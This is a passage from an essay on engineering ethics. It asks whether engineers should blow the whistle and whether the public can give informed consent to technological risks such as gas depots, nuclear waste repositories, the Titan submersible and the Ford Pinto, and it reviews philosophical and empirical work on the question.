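The survey cannot show that training caused the difference. Students who already cared about the public may have chosen those classes, or remembered them better. A quarter of 500 is only about 125 people, so the comparison of who acted probably involves few cases. The respondents also described their own behaviour, which people tend to remember as better than it was.

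Some engineers seem to want to act but lack the power. *Science, Business, and Public good* (Rottmann, 2025) describes a study of American mining engineers in which a small, critical group tried to act on their social responsibilities but had no authority to make the decisions. It also describes Australian pipeline engineers who used technical language to avoid wider duties to the public. Better classes might help the pipeline engineers, but the mining engineers needed someone to support them.

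### Heroes and professional bodies

The objection that such duties demand heroism is strongest against whistleblowing, which means taking a concern over an employer's head or to the public. In *City Engineer* the board admitted that engineers who do this will often lose their jobs, but it still ruled against the engineer because doing otherwise would have meant ignoring the code. A rule does little to protect the public if most people will break it when it matters, and it is hard to blame an engineer with a mortgage and children for keeping quiet about a risk that her city's leaders already knew about.

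But most of the steps in the codes are much less risky for the engineer. She can warn her client in a memo, and many clients will thank her for it. Refusing to sign may lose her an assignment. Only the last step, going to the authorities, is likely to end her career, and the board requires it only when there is real danger. In a 1982 case about wasteful spending on a defence contract, it held that an engineer had a right, but not a duty, to go to the authorities. The heroism objection is therefore a reason to limit the duty to blow the whistle, or to make whistleblowing safer, but it gives an engineer no reason to stay silent with her own client.

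The law has made whistleblowing somewhat safer. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, describes the changes in Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*. Since 1971, when he organised a conference of whistleblowers, many American health and safety statutes have begun to protect government employees who report violations. Under the False Claims Act, as Congress amended it in 1986, people who expose fraud against the government can keep part of the money the government recovers. It has recovered over $60 billion. These rewards do little for an engineer whose private employer has bought a lawful but less safe valve, because nobody has defrauded the government.

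Michael McFarland argued in the 1980s that engineers should act through their professional societies rather than alone. This fits Davis's argument, since an employer can replace one engineer who refuses but cannot easily replace a profession. A society could also check a member's concern before anyone published it, which would protect companies from false alarms. Cech and Finelli similarly want employers and societies to give engineers ways to make collective statements in the public interest.

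The state engineer who refused to issue the power plant permit shows how this can work on a small scale. Before refusing, he contacted the state's engineering registration board, which told him that he might lose his licence for preparing a permit that broke the regulations. He could then tell his superior that he was protecting his licence, which is easier than saying that he disagreed. Licensing boards do carry out such threats. Hubertz notes in *Public Interest, Professional Bargains* that two engineers lost their licences after walkways they had helped to design collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. But most American engineers have no licence to lose, and the worst that a professional society can do to them is expel them.

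It is doubtful that the societies want the job. Rottmann examined the websites of eight engineering organisations in Canada and the United States and found that they presented the public good as a product of industrial innovation. Websites are advertising, so they are weak evidence of what a society would do in a crisis. The 2024 survey found that training through professional societies made comparatively little difference to engineers, but that finding doesn't show whether a society would defend a member in trouble.

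Confidentiality is another obstacle. NSPE tells engineers to report violations of its code to professional bodies, but a company that hides its depot's risk figures cannot violate the code because it is not an engineer. An engineer who passed those figures to a society would be relying on the society being an "appropriate authority", and NSPE's code does not settle whether it is. A society that wanted to take this burden off its members could start by having that rule name it as an appropriate authority.

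## Can the public give informed consent to a technological risk?

If the gas company releases its figures, the ambient-risk rule will allow the engineer to go ahead with the depot. A surgeon would also need the patient's agreement, and some writers on engineering ethics think the public should have a similar power to refuse.

### Engineering as an experiment

The philosopher Mike Martin and the electrical engineer Roland Schinzinger made the best-known case for this in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. They argued that engineering is an experiment on the public. Engineers begin every project in partial ignorance and cannot be sure how it will turn out, because their models simplify the world and they cannot foresee everything people will do with a product. They also keep learning about a design after it leaves the factory, as Thiokol's engineers did when they found eroded O-rings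 in boosters that had already flown.

Martin and Schinzinger also listed differences between engineering and scientific experiments. A scientist assigns subjects at random to a treatment or control group, whereas people who live with a technology sort themselves by what they buy and where they can afford to live. A scientist experiments to gain knowledge, while an engineer mostly wants to build something that works. Medical researchers need their subjects' consent before they start, but engineers rarely ask anyone except the client. Martin and Schinzinger thought that engineers should seek consent from the people affected too. Fisher and Lightner (2009), in *Entering the Social Experiment*, quote their reason, that "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects." An engineer should advise the public as a responsible doctor advises a patient about a drug with possible side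 effects.

Calling every project an experiment is a stretch. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental only if people have little experience operating it. By this definition, Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is a mixed case because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years, but nobody has much experience of storing the waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

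Even on the narrower definition, the comparison with experiments explains why consent might matter. Krohn and Weyer (1994) point out in *Society as a laboratory* that society lets scientists make mistakes freely because laboratories contain the results. Scientists can interrupt or reverse what they do there, or the effects are too small to matter. When engineers test a new kind of reactor by running it, the neighbours suffer the consequences of any errors, so the usual excuse for experimental failure no longer applies.

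When engineers can identify the people at risk, Martin and Schinzinger asked for much the same consent that a doctor needs. When engineers cannot identify them, Martin and Schinzinger set two conditions instead. Someone must have spread the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. A group that represents the people at risk, because its members share "like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk," must also have consented on their behalf.

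### What engineers can disclose

Broome thought people would know too little even with a full set of risk figures. He began *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies* from the view, then new among academic engineers, that engineering is not a science. If so, an engineer who tells the public that a hazard is acceptable is not reporting a scientific result, and unlike a scientist, she has a duty to say which parts of her judgement go beyond the science.

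In the chlorine tank example, the residents' 0.2 per cent risk with the better valve comes from two numbers. One is the valve's failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which the manufacturer could have measured by opening valves thousands of times on a test bench. The other is the estimate that the tank will need its valve once in ten years, which may be one engineer's guess from experience with other tanks. If the tank needs the valve every five years, the risk doubles. A resident who sees only "0.2 per cent" cannot tell that the second number is much less certain than the first.

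Sometimes engineers have no risk estimate to disclose. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. According to Krohn and Weyer, the main American study of reactor safety, from the year before, did not include a fire in cable insulation among the possible causes of a major accident. So the plant's neighbours could not have agreed to that risk, however much the engineers had told them. Van de Poel concludes that Martin and Schinzinger's first condition sometimes cannot be met, because the information a rational person would need does not exist. He thinks doctors running trials usually know at least what might go wrong, even if they don't know how likely it is.

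That difference matters less than he suggests. People join the first human trial of a drug after researchers tell them that nobody knows all its effects. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook chapter, goes further and says that researchers experiment on people only when the hazards or their likelihood are uncertain. A person can agree to a risk that nobody fully understands if she knows that nobody does. Broome's disclosure would give her that knowledge, which is a good reason to add it to what Martin and Schinzinger ask for.

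Fisher and Lightner find a different gap between doctors and engineers. Doctors study the body, so they are trained to understand side effects, but engineers do not study society. An engineer who designs a phone knows how hot the battery will get, but not how the phone will affect teenagers' sleep or the taxi trade. Fisher and Lightner therefore want engineers to lay out several possible futures instead of predicting one. They also think that graduate students in engineering have a right to be told, before they join a research project, that it may have unintended consequences and attract public controversy. A laboratory director could cover this in the group's regular meetings.

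### Patients and neighbours

The philosopher Lotte Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compared the two fields and concluded that informed consent has to change when it moves from medicine to technology. She left out the most obvious difference, that a doctor treats one patient and an engineer affects thousands of people, because other writers had discussed it at length.

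The first difference she describes is in aims. Almost everybody agrees that health is worth having, and a sick person needs treatment now. People disagree much more about whether they need a particular technology. When Dutch phone companies put up antennas for third-generation mobile phones, opponents said the existing network was good enough for calls and messages and called the new masts "nothing but games-antennas for addicted consumers." While patients signing a consent form rarely want to argue about whether medicine should exist, people living under a phone mast may well want to argue about whether the mast should be there.

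Asveld's second difference is that doctors can estimate a risk without also judging whether it is worth taking. They test drugs in controlled conditions and prescribe them for narrow purposes, so a patient can usually accept the estimate and decide for herself. Engineers have to assume more, such as how people will use a machine or what might make it fail, and experts who make different assumptions reach different estimates. The third difference is that a patient has already accepted the basic ideas of medicine by going to a doctor, whereas people can live near a factory without accepting the ideas behind it.

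Asveld concludes that people at risk from a technology should get more debate than patients do, including debate about whether anyone needs the technology. But each person's judgement should be less decisive than a patient's, because it combines values, on which that person is the authority, with a risk estimate that an expert would probably make better.

The first conclusion seems right, but the second does not follow from the differences she describes. A competent patient may refuse an operation because she mistakenly distrusts the surgeon's figures, and the surgeon can try to persuade her but must not operate without her consent. If a neighbour's mistaken refusal should count for less than a patient's, the reason must be that the neighbour's refusal affects other people, which is the matter of scale that Asveld set aside.

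Medicine is also an imperfect model for informed consent. Asveld cites hospital research which found that patients often could only accept or refuse what the doctor proposed, and that many did not want a larger part in the decision.

### When one person can refuse for everyone

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's* "Informed Consent", a person consents by agreeing to what another will do to her. The gas company cannot give each neighbour this choice separately, because it cannot expose one of them to the depot without exposing them all. If every neighbour had the right to refuse, a single refusal would decide the matter for everyone.

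Large groups almost never agree unanimously. Suppose each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of accepting a risk and decides independently of the others. Seven astronauts would all accept it more than 99 per cent of the time, but twenty thousand neighbours would all accept it only about twice in a billion times. The last holdout could also demand nearly everything the depot was worth to the company, even if the danger didn't bother her.

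A veto also favours the risks people already face. A single refusal would keep the tankers on the road, although they are more dangerous overall than the depot. The people on the tanker routes never consented to the tankers either, but they have no way to object because the veto covers only new projects.

Hansson gives two more reasons for keeping informed consent out of decisions about groups. The first is that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the group. A doctor knows who is on the operating table, but the people at risk from a gas depot include passing drivers, families who will move into the town later and children not yet born. His more important reason is that asking for consent focuses attention on whether people will accept a finished proposal. The company chooses the depot's site, size and fuel before it asks the neighbours. They might have preferred a smaller depot five miles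 away, but they can only say yes or no to this one. Hansson would let people take part earlier, while engineers are still working out the alternatives.

These objections do not apply to every technology. Van de Poel notes that some risks fall mainly on individuals, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, while the risks of a reactor meltdown or a chemical plant explosion are collective. People can choose not to buy a sunscreen if the label lists its ingredients. Hansson, too, thinks that companies may be able to get informed consent from individual customers and employees. The air bag switch is a good example. Where people can be given such a choice, the medical model works and engineers have little excuse for not using it.

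### Letting a group decide

When people can't opt out individually, Martin and Schinzinger would let a representative group consent for them. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can still block the project. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is informed consent, since some of the people at risk will have said no. If the neighbours vote on the depot and 51 per cent accept it, the other 9,800 people will live beside it against their will.

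A majority vote may still be the fairest way to decide, but its result depends heavily on who votes. The depot's neighbours are 4 per cent of the county. If the whole county votes, the depot would win easily even if every neighbour opposed it, because the other 96 per cent would be safer with it. If only the neighbours vote, people on the tanker routes have no say. Martin and Schinzinger's condition that the representatives share the same exposure to risk favours letting the neighbours decide, which is sensible because they are the ones whose risk will rise.

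NSPE's *Community Engagement for Infrastructure Projects* gives a hypothetical case of a public consultation that produces the answer a city wants. The city plans to upgrade a highway through Community P, a poorly served neighbourhood. A consulting firm holds the public meetings during working hours and in Community Q, which is hard to reach from P by public transport. It accepts no written comments and holds no online meetings. The alternative route for the highway runs through Community Q, so many of the people who attend are happy for the road to go through P. The firm then reports that Community P supports the project, citing the lack of significant opposition, and leaves out where and when it held the meetings.

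NSPE's Board of Ethical Review found the firm's actions unethical, although city leaders had asked for the meetings to run this way. It ruled that the project's lead engineer should challenge the report, first with the firm and then with the city. If neither acts, she must decide whether to report the firm to the state licensing board. The ruling is useful because it makes engineers responsible for honest consultation as well as honest calculations. But the board objected to a misleading report, and its decision does not give Community P the right to refuse the road. A firm that held fair meetings, reported that most of the neighbourhood was opposed and built the road anyway would satisfy the board.

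### What people would agree to

Some philosophers avoid the problem of collecting consent by asking what people would agree to if they were rational and well informed. Doctors reason this way about an unconscious patient after a car crash. They can't ask her, so they do what she would almost certainly want.

An engineer could argue that a rational neighbour would accept the depot because the added risk is tiny and she probably uses gas herself. This is a reasonable argument that the depot is fair, but it does not show that anyone has consented to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to similar arguments in political theory, saying that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The neighbours can answer for themselves. If one says no, and the company replies that she would say yes if she were rational, it has replaced her judgement with its own, which consent is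 supposed to prevent.

### Paying people to accept a risk

Paying people for the added risk seems to respect their judgement better, since they can turn the money down. Regulators value a life at $10 million, which puts the depot's added risk at $10 a year for each neighbour, or $200,000 a year for all 20,000. The company could offer ten times that and probably still find the depot worth building.

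In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that people may not respond as this arithmetic suggests. They asked residents of a part of Switzerland that the government was considering for a radioactive waste repository whether they would accept it in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When they asked the same question with an offer of yearly compensation for each resident, ranging from about $2,000 to $6,500, support fell to 24.6 per cent. They then raised the offer for people who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

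Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had thought of the repository as a duty, because the country had to put its waste somewhere. The offer of money made accepting it a sale instead, and most people did not want to sell. Alternatively, a large payment may make the danger look larger, although the researchers found little sign of this in the answers. The respondents were also answering a survey, not signing an agreement, and some may have said no in the hope of a better offer.

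The survey is a warning for the chlorine company, whose neighbours might have accepted the cheaper valve in return for a share of the $50,000. But it doesn't show that payment is always a mistake. The depot is a private business, so its neighbours may feel no duty to host it and may think it only fair for the company to pay them. The drawback in this case is that a family behind on its rent will accept an offer that a richer family would refuse, so companies that buy consent will tend to build where people are poor.

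### Asking a town to take nuclear waste

Governments have tried hardest to get a community's consent when they need somewhere to bury nuclear waste. Under consent-based siting, the government or a waste company looks for communities willing to host a repository before choosing a site, and a community can later withdraw.

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for a nuclear waste repository over the state's objections, and Nevada fought the project for decades. A federal commission recommended consent-based siting in 2012, and the Department of Energy later adopted this approach in its search for a temporary storage site. As of 2026, the country still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its power plants.

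Other countries that asked communities for consent first have made more progress. In Sweden, the municipality of Östhammar had the power to refuse a repository, and its council voted 38 to 7 in 2020 to accept one. Construction began in January 2025. In Canada, the waste organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario in November 2024, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both said they were willing to proceed. The project still faces years of federal review.

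These results support asking early and letting communities refuse, but the communities that say yes are not typical. Östhammar already had a nuclear power station, so many of its voters knew the industry and some worked in it. People also still disagree about who must consent. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court over the Canadian site, arguing that it too should have counted as a host. If the waste must stay safe for 10,000 years, whoever signs is also deciding for about 400 generations.

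A government may ask for a community's consent and then stop asking if the community refuses. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden, where Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had done their survey, rejected the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. Switzerland then passed a law that removed the cantons' veto. The national parliament now makes the final decision, or the whole country does if enough citizens demand a referendum. The change makes sense if every canton would refuse and the waste must go somewhere, but it also lets the rest of the country outvote the people beside the site, just as the county could outvote the depot's neighbours.

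### Conditions in place of consent

Van de Poel tries to protect people without asking each of them for permission. He took the requirements for research on human beings from the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American regulations known as the Common Rule, and grouped them under four principles: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat people justly. He then adapted the requirements to new technologies and arrived at sixteen conditions.

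The first seven conditions aim to limit harm that nobody can predict. Engineers should learn what they can from laboratory and field tests before introducing the technology, then introduce it gradually, monitor its effects and be able to stop. They should also keep society from becoming so dependent on the technology that stopping becomes too hard. The eighth condition requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit, and the ninth requires a clear division of responsibility among the companies, engineers and governments involved.

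Van de Poel replaces individual consent with four conditions. The people affected must be informed, and a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment. Those affected must also be able to influence how the experiment starts, runs and ends, and to withdraw from it. Because majority approval could sacrifice a few people for the rest, three further conditions protect vulnerable people, require a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and call for compensation where harm cannot be reversed.

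The condition on withdrawal is the hardest to apply to the gas depot. If withdrawing means that the company must close the depot, every neighbour has a veto again. If it means that a neighbour may move away, she can do that already, but at her own expense and after the depot has lowered the price of her house. The company could make withdrawal a real option by offering to buy any neighbour's house at its price before the announcement. It could then resell the houses and lose only the difference. The offer would not help someone whose job, school and parents are all in the town.

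Each of van de Poel's conditions holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the conditions with experience. This makes them more practical than a veto, but it also lets a company argue that the benefits of its depot are a strong enough reason to override the neighbours' right to withdraw. Individual consent protects people because such arguments cannot override it.

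His framework also covers less than the ambient-risk rule does. Engineers know a great deal about chlorine tanks and relief valves, so a new tank is barely experimental by his definition, but its neighbours have as much at stake as they would with a new technology. Most of the conditions would suit ordinary projects just as well. There is even less reason to relax them for a familiar hazard, because the engineer can tell people exactly what they are accepting.

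### Tests in public

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) apply the demand for consent to robots and AI. They argue that companies now test such systems on people who do not know they are taking part. They want companies to tell people that they are the subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a real chance to opt out. Facebook could easily have done this in one of their cases, when it altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether it could change their moods.

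Informed consent is hard to obtain from bystanders such as Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. No form signed by Uber's staff or customers could have covered her. For such cases, Millar and Heppner rely on a second principle from medicine, that researchers must not withhold established treatment from their subjects. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system to test its software. A rule against removing existing protections would have helped Herzberg even though nobody could have asked for her consent. Millar and Heppner also want companies to report accidents publicly, so that people have information on which to base their consent.

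In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, except that the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts Hansson's point that giving every person a veto would stop most technological progress. He still thinks that companies should not build AI that might destroy humanity without collective consent, which for him would require elections in which well-informed voters made AI risk a central issue. Even this demanding standard would leave out most of the people at risk, because elections are national. American voters could consent only for Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population.

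## Do law and the market already express the public's consent?

The gas company cannot get a signature from everyone who lives near its depot, but it could argue that it already has their consent. The townspeople buy gas, some work in the industry, and most of the adults can vote for the legislators who decide how companies may store fuel. This would be implicit consent, inferred from what people do. If it counts, an engineer with a lawful project and a paying client may already have all the public consent she needs.

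### What people's choices reveal

The argument from the market starts with risks people take knowingly. *Safety at Any Price*, an economist's article from 1977, points out that most of us dislike risking injury or death but do so consciously for what we get in return. A motorcyclist could have bought a car, so her purchase may be better evidence of the risk she accepts than her answer to a survey would be, since she bears the consequences of a bad decision.

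In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to turn this idea into a measurement. He assumed that society reaches an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so he could infer from accident records how much risk people will accept. Economists call this approach revealed preferences. For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. For activities people chose, such as skiing, he took the benefit to be what the average participant spent. For those they could not easily avoid, such as using electric power, he used the activity's contribution to their income.

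Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975) lists Starr's main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, which Starr explained by saying that we are loath to let others do to us "what we happily do to ourselves." The acceptable risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. Starr suggested that people judged other risks against the death rate from disease, about one death per million hours of life.

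Jobs provide better evidence than skiing, because employers may have to pay people to take a risk. Suppose two factories offer the same work, but at one of them one more worker in 10,000 dies each year, and that factory has to pay $1,000 a year more to fill its vacancies. For every 10,000 workers, the riskier factory pays an extra $10 million a year and has, on average, one extra death. Economists say that these workers value a statistical life at $10 million. American regulators use a similar figure, which comes largely from studies that look for such premiums in real wages.

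Suppose an engineer could remove the extra danger with a machine guard that costs $3,000 per worker each year. If the workers understand the risk and would accept it for $1,000 a year, they would prefer a $1,500 raise to the guard, and the raise would cost the company less. An engineer who insisted on the guard would be overruling the workers she meant to protect.

### Starr's numbers

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. Starr had based his third-power rule partly on a comparison of miners' wages with accident rates. But miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the relationship between pay and danger became roughly a straight line. In the best fit to Starr's data, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities like skiing and with about the sixth power for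 involuntary ones.

The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Driving is also an odd example of an involuntary risk. The two refitted curves crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depended on the size of the benefit and disappeared where the curves met.

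Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the combined sales of electricity, gas and sanitary services instead would give only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen still thought people probably accept more risk when they have some control over it, and Starr had attached caveats to his figures.

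Even if the factor of 1,000 were right, it would count against inferring the neighbours' consent from the market, because it would mean that people's own purchases are a poor guide to the risks they will accept from others. The involuntary risks in Starr's data do not show what people agreed to either, because people live with many risks they cannot stop.

### What people say when asked

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people directly about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged whether each one was too risky, about right or safer than it needed to be. The instructions reminded them that extra safety has a price. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that half of the judgements were that the activity should be safer,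 40 per cent that its risk was appropriate, and 10 per cent that it could be riskier. If society had already found the balance people wanted, far fewer judgements should have favoured more safety.

Fox-Glassman and Weber ran the survey again in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. This time participants judged that an activity should be safer in only 25.8 per cent of cases, and that its risk was appropriate in 66.4 per cent. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the main reason is probably that many of the activities had become less dangerous, partly because of regulation. American smoking rates, for instance, had fallen from 34 per cent to 19 per cent. Part of the change may come from the difference in participants, since the Oregon group was unusually concerned about the environment.

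The second survey gives more support to the view that law and the market express consent, although a quarter of the judgements still went against the existing level of risk. Its averages can also hide disagreement. Participants who wanted less risk said how many times safer the activity should be, and those who would allow more said how many times riskier it could be. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet their average adjustment was close to 1, which Fox-Glassman and Weber take to mean that people found the present risk acceptable. But this average is a geometric mean. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would allow them to be ten times riskier, it is exactly 1, although neither is satisfied.

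The two surveys also gave different results on whether people accept more risk in return for more benefit, as Starr believed they do. In 1978 the acceptable risk rose somewhat with the perceived benefit (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups of participants). The 2013 survey found no significant relationship. Both samples were small, and survey respondents can ask for a safer car without having to pay for it.

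Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people to rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, and found that those who saw more benefit in an activity saw much less risk in it. Someone who buys a motorcycle may think that riding is safer than it is, in which case her purchase would not show that she accepts the real risk.

### Ignorance and weak bargaining power

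Workers may misjudge their risks too. *Safety at Any Price* cites data that put a guard's risk of accidental death at fourteen times a fisherman's, which few people choosing between the two jobs would have guessed. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen had taken the figures from life insurance records, which also counted deaths unrelated to work. So the workers probably did not know the risks of their jobs, and the economists who used their wages to put a value on those risks may not have known them either.

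A low premium can also have more than one explanation. About one American logger in 1,000 dies at work each year. If a life is valued at $10 million, a logger should earn about $10,000 a year extra for the danger. Otway and Cohen cite guides to setting industrial pay in which job hazards account for at most 10 per cent of the wage, which would be $5,000 for a worker on $50,000. Loggers may mind danger less than most people do, and so have accepted it for little extra pay. But some of them may live in a town where the only other employer is a petrol station, and their wages alone would not distinguish the two cases.

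Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi found a clearer sign of unequal bargaining power in a 2010 study of immigrants in the United States. Mexican immigrants had much more dangerous jobs than native-born workers and received little extra pay for the danger. Those who did not speak English well received the least. These workers may not have known the risks or had better jobs available, so their low pay for danger does not show that they valued their lives less.

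In 2024, Vox reporter Sigal Samuel made a similar reply to the claim that "our use is our consent" to AI products. Samuel argued that many users know little about the downsides and that some fear falling behind at work if they refuse.

The market argument is even weaker for the gas depot's neighbours, since they are not parties to the bargain. The company might say that they chose to live there and that houses near a depot are cheap. That is a fair point about people who moved in after the depot opened and knew about it, but not about those who already lived there.

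### The Titan waivers

People who sign a waiver seem to have consented explicitly, so they should be the easiest case for the view that the market expresses consent. In June 2023 the submersible Titan, whose hull was made partly of carbon fibre, imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, had charged passengers up to $250,000. The company's waiver mentioned death repeatedly and warned that no regulator had approved or certified the vessel.

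The US Coast Guard concluded in its August 2025 report that the disaster was preventable, and blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. People on board had heard a loud bang as the submersible surfaced from a dive in 2022, and the hull's sensors had recorded data that should have led the company to investigate. OceanGate did not investigate properly, and dived again in 2023. It also called its paying passengers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels.

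OceanGate's passengers were in much the same position as the Challenger astronauts, who knew about the ice but not about the O-rings. The passengers had agreed to dive in an uncertified vessel, and a competent adult may be entitled to do that. But OceanGate could not have told them how badly the hull was damaged, because it did not know. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, was piloting the submersible and died with them. A company can disclose in a waiver only the risks it knows about, and companies that inspect less thoroughly tend to know less.

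The Coast Guard also faulted the government. OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations in 2018 after he raised safety concerns, and he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. The investigators thought a prompt response might have led the government to step in years before the accident. Hearing his warnings would have helped the passengers more than a longer waiver.

### Permission by law

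The argument from law rests on public procedures rather than on what each person knows or buys. Voters elect legislators, who pass a statute on dangerous chemicals and tell an agency to write the detailed standards. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and has to answer the important ones. A local board may hold a hearing before it issues a permit for a particular tank, and anyone who thinks the officials have exceeded their powers can sue. Unlike the market, this process gives the neighbours a say even if they never buy anything from the company.

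Starr left the final decision to this process. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, report Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risks. They argue that American limits on risk have largely come from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and object that AI companies are now setting such limits for themselves. Legislators have also treated acceptable risk as theirs to decide. At a joint hearing in the 96th U.S. Congress (1979–80), the opening speaker asked how Congress could make trade-offs between risks and benefits "wisely and effectively."

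Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found large differences in the cost of each life saved, both between agencies and between programmes. If laws expressed a settled public view about acceptable risk, we might expect the government to pay roughly the same to save a life in each case. *Risk Within Reason* similarly argues that society overreacts to some risks, such as traces of carcinogens, and almost ignores others.

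These differences may reflect what people want. The public may care more about a death from an involuntary or frightening hazard than about a death on the road, and legislators would be right to take that into account. But lobbying or a recent disaster could produce the same differences, so we cannot tell from the laws alone how much of the pattern comes from the public's values.

### The Pinto and the federal rules

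The Ford Pinto met the federal safety rules of its day. When Ford began selling it in 1970, the federal standard for fuel systems required a frontal crash test but not a rear one. Regulators had proposed a rear-impact test in 1969, and carmakers had objected to early versions. A rear-impact requirement first applied to the 1977 models.

In 1972 another car hit a Pinto that had stalled on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Evidence at the trial showed that Ford's prototypes had leaked fuel in rear-impact tests at about 20 miles an hour, and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in rear impacts at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

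Ford's compliance with the standard does not show that the public had agreed to the tank. Regulators had said they wanted a rear-impact test and were still arguing about its details. In the 1966 statute they worked under, Congress had also defined a safety standard as a minimum and provided that meeting one would not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability.

The market did not settle the question either. Gary Schwartz, a law professor who re-examined the case in 1991, found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for small cars of the time, but its share of deaths in rear-end fires was about twice its share of cars on the road. A buyer who compared overall safety might reasonably have chosen the Pinto. She could not have known that she could have a much safer tank for $15.30 more, because Ford did not offer her the choice.

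### Silence as consent

Sometimes the legislature has considered a risk and decided to allow it, but that leaves open whether everyone who lives under its laws has consented to the decision. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent to its laws, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway." David Hume replied in 1748 that most poor people cannot leave their country, since they know no foreign language and live from day to day on their wages. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

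The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepted in 1979 that silence can be consent in the right conditions. In his example, the chairman of a board proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, because they know that he is asking for their agreement and how long they have to answer. Objecting is also easy and would do them little harm. Simmons thought that merely living in a country does not meet these conditions.

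A permit hearing for the gas depot comes closer to expressing consent. The board announces it, sets a deadline and accepts written comments, so a neighbour who knows about the hearing and stays at home has had a chance to object. But in Simmons's example the chairman presumably takes objections seriously. If one member objected and the chairman said that the meeting would be on Tuesday anyway, the other members' silence would be weak evidence of consent, because they could reasonably have thought that objecting was pointless. The depot's neighbours are in this position if the board can grant the permit over their objections, as it usually can.

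Defenders of the legal argument can say that the neighbours have consented to the procedure rather than to each result, as card players accept the rules before they see their hands. This works for people who helped to choose the procedure or could opt out of it. It is harder to apply to a child, or to a foreign resident who has no vote. Elections are also a crude way to consent to particular risks, because people who vote for a senator are also voting on taxes, schools and war, and chemical storage may not come up.

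A better defence would drop the word "consent". Governments collect taxes from people who voted against them, and most of us think they are entitled to do so if the election was fair. Governments may be entitled to permit a gas depot for the same reason. On this view, a neighbour who loses at the hearing has a duty to respect the decision even though she never agreed to it.

### Passengers and bystanders

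American law on commercial spaceflight treats people who choose a risk differently from people who live near it. Under a 2004 statute and the regulations that followed, a company must tell its passengers in writing about the known hazards, the possibility of unknown ones and the safety record of its vehicles. It must also tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for passengers. Passengers can ask questions and must consent in writing. Congress has largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people on board, and in 2024 it extended this restriction to January 2028.

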